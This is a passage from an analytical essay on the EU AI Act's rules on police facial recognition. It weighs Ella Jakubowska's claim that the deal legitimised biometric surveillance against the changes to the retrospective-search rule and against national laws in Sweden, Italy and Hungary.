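She was right about exports. Under Article 2, the Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the EU, and systems elsewhere if their output is used in the EU. A European company can therefore sell a banned system to a foreign police force for use abroad. Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International made the same objection, calling this "a dangerous double standard" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams.

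### How the retrospective rule became weaker

The deal exceeded Jakubowska's expectations, which she called "depressingly low", only on retrospective identification. She wrote that limiting it to serious crimes could improve on existing practice, "depending on the wording". Bertuzzi expected the conditions to resemble those for live identification, which would have closed much of the gap Jakubowska had pointed out on 4 December.

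The deal's wording changed within two weeks. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of Parliament, said that the full text of 22 December contained a loophole, absent from the original deal, that let police search recordings without court approval. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reports her account, citing Politico. Hahn belonged to the same political group as Dragoş Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, so the criticism did not come only from campaigners or the deal's usual opponents.

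The Reclaim Your Face coalition gave a similar account in early 2024 in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. It wrote that pressure from governments, reportedly led by France, had forced Parliament to delete a limit to "serious cross-border crimes" and weaken the remaining safeguards. It also accused the Spanish presidency of breaking a promise that nothing substantive would change after 8 December.

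Parliament's own announcement confirms the central point. Parliament had promised a limit to people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", while the European Commission's *Article 26* refers to "a criminal offence". But the announcement did not mention a cross-border requirement, so the public record does not show whether the negotiators had agreed to one.

Neither Biometric Update nor the coalition reports a reply from the negotiators. In the negotiators' defence, the Council had announced that technical work would continue, and Bertuzzi had warned on 9 December that political points could still change. But removing the word "serious" made a large practical difference, so it is hard to call it a technical correction.

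Under the deal as announced, the police could not have used retrospective identification on a shoplifter filmed by a shop's camera unless shoplifting counted as a serious crime. Under Article 26, they can search a database for the unknown thief's name without approval if objective facts link the person in the footage to the theft. To search other recordings for a suspect they have already identified, they need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting. Each search must also be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, so an authority could refuse to approve one for a minor theft.

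Hahn was therefore right that police can sometimes search without a court's approval, but the rule still requires it in other cases. The coalition's warning that "just a vague link" to the threat of a crime could be enough is too strong, because Article 26 requires the threat to be genuine and bans untargeted searches. The rule closely resembles the presidency's October proposal, which also distinguished between identifying an unknown suspect and following a known one.

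It is still stricter than the Council's December text, under which police would only have had to report deploying a system. The final law's provisions on late approval for live searches and its list of crimes are also narrower than those the governments tabled. These differences support the credit Jakubowska gave to Parliament's side. In her thread she congratulated its members and their advisers and assistants, the "unsung heroes", and wrote that the outcome would clearly have been much worse if governments had got their way.

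She ended the thread by thanking journalists for bringing some transparency to a "deeply opaque process" and complained that people had to rely on Twitter to learn about a law that would affect everyone. Negotiators later changed the retrospective rule before the public had seen any full text of the deal, which strengthens her complaint.

The Article 5 bans she discussed took effect on 2 February 2025. The retrospective rule does not yet apply, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Article 26 duties for biometric and police systems until 2 December 2027. Public authorities already using such systems by then will generally have until August 2030 to comply.

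## Did the deal legitimise biometric surveillance, as she said?

The AI Act lets national governments give police the power to use live facial recognition within limits, but does not itself grant that power. Sweden and Italy both moved to grant it in 2026. Whether the deal "legitimised" biometric surveillance depends on what the word means, and on whether one compares the Act with the full ban Parliament had wanted or with no EU rules at all.

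### Who said what

Jakubowska's wording became stronger over time. In December 2023 she spoke of steps to legalise live public facial recognition. In EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (1 May 2024), which she signed as head of policy, she was still fairly careful about live identification, calling the final Act a "potentially dystopian step towards legalising" it. But she then wrote that the Act "legitimises these horrifying practices" by allowing live identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in a range of contexts.

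The warnings about a bad precedent came from others. In Amnesty International's *EU*, a response to the December deal, the organisation's AI adviser Mher Hakobyan said the EU institutions had set "a devastating precedent globally". In a release that Pressenza dates to 18 January 2024, the Reclaim Your Face coalition wrote that the EU would have "rubber-stamped biometric mass surveillance", giving governments carte blanche and setting "a chilling global precedent". Jakubowska may well have agreed, but the release does not carry her name.

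In May, she hoped the Act could set "an important global precedent" by accepting that some AI systems are incompatible with a democratic society and must be banned, an idea that industry and conservative lawmakers had opposed. She also wanted campaigners to keep the Act's loopholes out of national laws, and announced a guide to more than ten opportunities to influence what happened next. So she thought the Act had opened the way to live facial recognition, but that individual countries could still refuse it.

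### The argument for "legitimises"

Jakubowska's argument starts from the claim that no EU country had ever "explicitly" allowed live public facial recognition. The word "explicitly" matters because her Euronews essay had listed countries where the authorities were already using facial recognition in some form. Police can adopt a technology under general powers, without a law that mentions it. Doing so leaves them open to legal challenge, and a government that wants a firmer legal basis for the practice has to justify it to its parliament.

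The Act makes it easier for governments to legalise biometric surveillance. It names the technology, lists the purposes for which police may use it, and sets conditions. A government can copy these provisions into a national bill and tell its critics that the EU has already found them compatible with fundamental rights. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, described the result as "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now replied in *Human rights protections…with exceptions* that it was really "a guidebook" on how to use the technology.

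Access Now was right that a ban with exceptions is not a full ban, but most laws that restrict police powers could be called guidebooks too. A law against tapping phones without a warrant makes tapping with a warrant respectable, and also makes it possible to punish officers who don't get one. Whether people see such a law as a restraint or as permission depends on whether they accept its exceptions, and Jakubowska thought no exception was acceptable.

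Hakobyan defended that stricter view by saying that "no safeguards can prevent" the harm, citing Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad, the Occupied Palestinian Territories and elsewhere. None of these places operates under the Act's conditions, so the research can't show that the European safeguards would fail, even if it can show that facial recognition has done harm.

Jakubowska's charge is weakest on emotion recognition. The Act classes it as high-risk and does not ban police and border guards from using it. But according to recital 63, which specifically mentions tools for detecting emotions, classing a system as high-risk does not mean its use is lawful under other EU or national laws, so a court could still find it unlawful. "Legitimises" is therefore too strong for emotion recognition in the legal sense, although police forces and vendors may still take the high-risk label as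 a sign of approval.

### Could the exceptions justify permanent scanning?

Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, argued in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that any public space could be put under permanent surveillance, because there would always be someone to look for. He said that European arrest warrants were out for more than 6,000 people for the offences listed in the Act, but gave no source for the number. Jakubowska had made a similar point about missing children and terrorist threats, without giving a figure. Breyer concluded that the law "legitimises and normalises a culture of mistrust".

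The number alone does not support his conclusion about permanent scanning. Whoever authorises a search must find it necessary and proportionate, with limits on its time and place. A robber being wanted somewhere in Europe is a weak reason to scan a particular square in Lisbon. Police would need some grounds for thinking he might be there.

The Act does not set a maximum length for a search, limit the number of people on a watchlist, or stop police from applying again when an authorisation runs out. A lenient judge could approve one search after another at a busy station. Breyer had found a weakness, but whether it leads to permanent surveillance depends on national law and the people who apply it.

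He also argued that the weakened rule on retrospective searches would let cities use recordings to remove homeless people for trespassing, which he said had happened in Como, or to prosecute people who spray graffiti. He added that it did not rule out searches for demonstrators, such as the searches after the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg. Both cases predate the Act, so although they show how authorities use such powers, they are not evidence that the Act encouraged that use.

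### What the Act leaves to governments

The main legal reply to Jakubowska is that the Act alone does not allow police to use live identification. Under Article 5(5), the practice remains illegal in each country until that country passes detailed rules allowing it, and the government must notify the Commission of those rules within 30 days of adopting them. Recital 37 confirms that a country may allow all, some or none of the listed purposes. Recital 38 adds that the Act is "not intended to provide the legal basis" that police need for processing personal data.

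Governments may also adopt stricter rules. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports that the Commission reminded them of this right for facial recognition, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation when they approved the technical details in early 2024. In the same article, Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, called the rule only "an in-principle prohibition". He pointed out that police must notify two supervisory authorities when they use live identification, but not necessarily when they ask for approval. The supervisors may therefore hear of a search only after it is over, and without the sensitive operational details.

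Defenders of the deal can also say that data-protection law still applies, though this is a better answer for retrospective searches than for live ones. Under recital 38, the Act's conditions for live identification take priority over the special rule on biometric data in the EU's police data-protection directive, so that rule adds little protection in the cases that worried Jakubowska most.

Without the Act, there would have been no EU-wide ban on live facial recognition. Governments could already pass laws allowing it, subject to data-protection and human-rights law, and the Act narrowed the grounds for doing so. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have ruled out such laws altogether. Jakubowska was comparing the Act with that position, and by that standard it is clearly permissive. But the governments had refused a full ban, and if the talks had failed, police could have had more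 freedom to use the technology.

### Sweden and Italy

If the Act works as a blueprint, national laws should follow its wording, and Sweden's draft law does so closely. Biometric Update's *Swedish proposal tests AI Act's live public facial recognition limits* reports that a proposal there dates from December 2023, the month of the deal, and that the government appointed an inquiry to decide whether it would be legal under the Act. The government's later draft appears in Lagrådet's *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (2025), a submission to the council that reviews Swedish bills. Two consecutive headings in the submission state that the Act bans live facial recognition but that countries can provide for exceptions.

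Sweden's parliament approved the proposal, and the law took effect on 1 July 2026. *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) takes its definition of the technology and its list of crimes directly from the AI Act, and covers both the police and the security service.

Italy's plans were more contentious. The title of the government's draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), describes it as adapting Italian law to the AI Act. This is perhaps the best evidence for Jakubowska's charge, because the government was presenting its own choice as the implementation of EU law. The Act does not require any country to allow live facial recognition.

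The table compares the Act with the Swedish law and with the Italian decree's rules on live identification, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* described them in September 2026.

| | AI Act | Sweden | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a search | Judge or independent authority | Court for investigations; prosecutor for preventing crime or enforcing a sentence | Public prosecutor |
| Longest authorisation | No fixed maximum | One month | 15 days, with a 15-day extension |
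| Missing persons | Any | Only suspected victims of crime | Any |
| If approval is refused | Stop and delete the data, except input lawfully acquired under other laws | Stop and delete the data | Stop and delete the data, except data lawfully obtained on another legal basis |

Both countries set time limits that the Act lacks, and Sweden also narrowed one of the permitted purposes. These limits make the permanent scanning Breyer described harder. To scan a railway station for a year, the Swedish police would need at least 12 permits in a row, because each can last no more than a month. Each permit has to name the person they are looking for, and each time they would have to show that the search was absolutely necessary in that place.

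The Swedish law has weaknesses too. When the police apply for other kinds of secret surveillance, an independent representative can argue for people's privacy in court, but the law doesn't allow this for live facial recognition. Police must usually inform the person they identified in an investigation, once secrecy allows, but they don't have to inform the other people whose faces they scanned.

Italy's exception to the deletion rule may repeat a loophole in the AI Act. The country's data-protection authority approved the draft on 14 July on condition that, among other things, the government define when the police could keep data from an unauthorised search. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the version the government approved in August still did not do so. The exception's wording closely resembles recital 35 of the Act, which exempts input "legally acquired" under other laws from deletion. If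 Italian officials took the wording from there, they copied the Act's ambiguity as well as its safeguards.

The larger dispute in Italy was over a different article of the decree, which allowed the police to collect the biometric data of people passing through squares, stadiums or public events and store it for seven days in case someone committed a crime. According to *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026), the government argued that collecting data and recognising people are separate stages, and that biometric processing would happen only after an offence. The data-protection authority wanted this written explicitly into the article, which it thought covered too many places.

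One critic, Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, said the decree risked "allowing the mass collection of biometric data in public spaces", against the spirit of the Act. A Commission spokesperson also warned Italy, calling the Act's rule on live identification "a clear prohibition". The government then approved the decree with changes on 4 August, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists checks by a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archives, and deletion of images after seven days. After Italy switched on live facial recognition, McConvey reported that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

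The Italian case partly supports both sides. The Act gave Benifei and the Commission a standard to hold the government to, and the government changed its text. But the decree's article on live identification mostly repeated the Act's exceptions, so it caused less controversy than the one on stored data, even though Parliament had voted to ban live identification three years earlier.

### Hungary and the lack of enforcement

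Hungary went much further than the exceptions allow. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* reports that in March 2025 the country adopted amendments permitting live identification of protesters, including people at Budapest Pride, and of people suspected of minor infractions. Taking part in a banned march is not among the Act's listed crimes. EDRi's *AI Act* page includes a legal analysis concluding that the Hungarian legislation violates the Act.

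Hungary's case is poor evidence that the Act's exceptions legitimised biometric surveillance, because Hungary ignored them and might have ignored a total ban as well. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that the Act bans live identification by default, because EDRi reports that the EU did not intervene despite repeated appeals. In September 2025, 31 digital-rights groups complained that the Commission's lack of response was making other governments hesitate to apply the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Many countries had also missed the deadline for naming a regulator.

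Hungary could also try to avoid the ban by matching photographs of marchers days later, using the gap Jakubowska described before the final trilogue.

The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, were more encouraging for campaigners. EDRi wrote that they generally put fundamental rights first and closed the "dangerous loophole" over what counts as national security, so that governments could no longer invoke national security without a credible justification. EDRi is one of the Act's main critics, so its assessment is good evidence that the guidelines narrowed the exemption. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what the exemption covers.

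These later assessments are EDRi's. Jakubowska does not appear to have commented publicly under her own name on the Hungarian, Swedish or Italian laws.

### Older laws and the 2026 amendments

Data-protection authorities have been more willing to act. Austrian police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. After a digital-rights group complained, the national authority ruled this unlawful, according to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* reports that Greece's authority ruled against a €4 million police programme that included facial recognition software.

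Both decisions support the argument that the Act left other protections in place. They also suggest that someone scanned by the police may do better relying on data-protection law than on the Act's bans. But the Austrian case concerned a retrospective search, and neither decision tests the new laws on live identification.

The European Parliament and Council had a chance to revisit the compromise when they amended the Act in July 2026. They removed none of the existing bans and added two, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch complains in *The AI Omnibus* that the amendments still permit emotion recognition against migrants and the use of European surveillance technology on people outside the EU.

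The new bans, due to apply from 2 December 2026, brought the total from eight to ten. They do not restrict facial recognition, but they are some evidence for Jakubowska's more hopeful prediction about precedent, at least within the EU. Lawmakers had accepted in 2023 that some uses of AI should be illegal, and less than three years later they added to the list.
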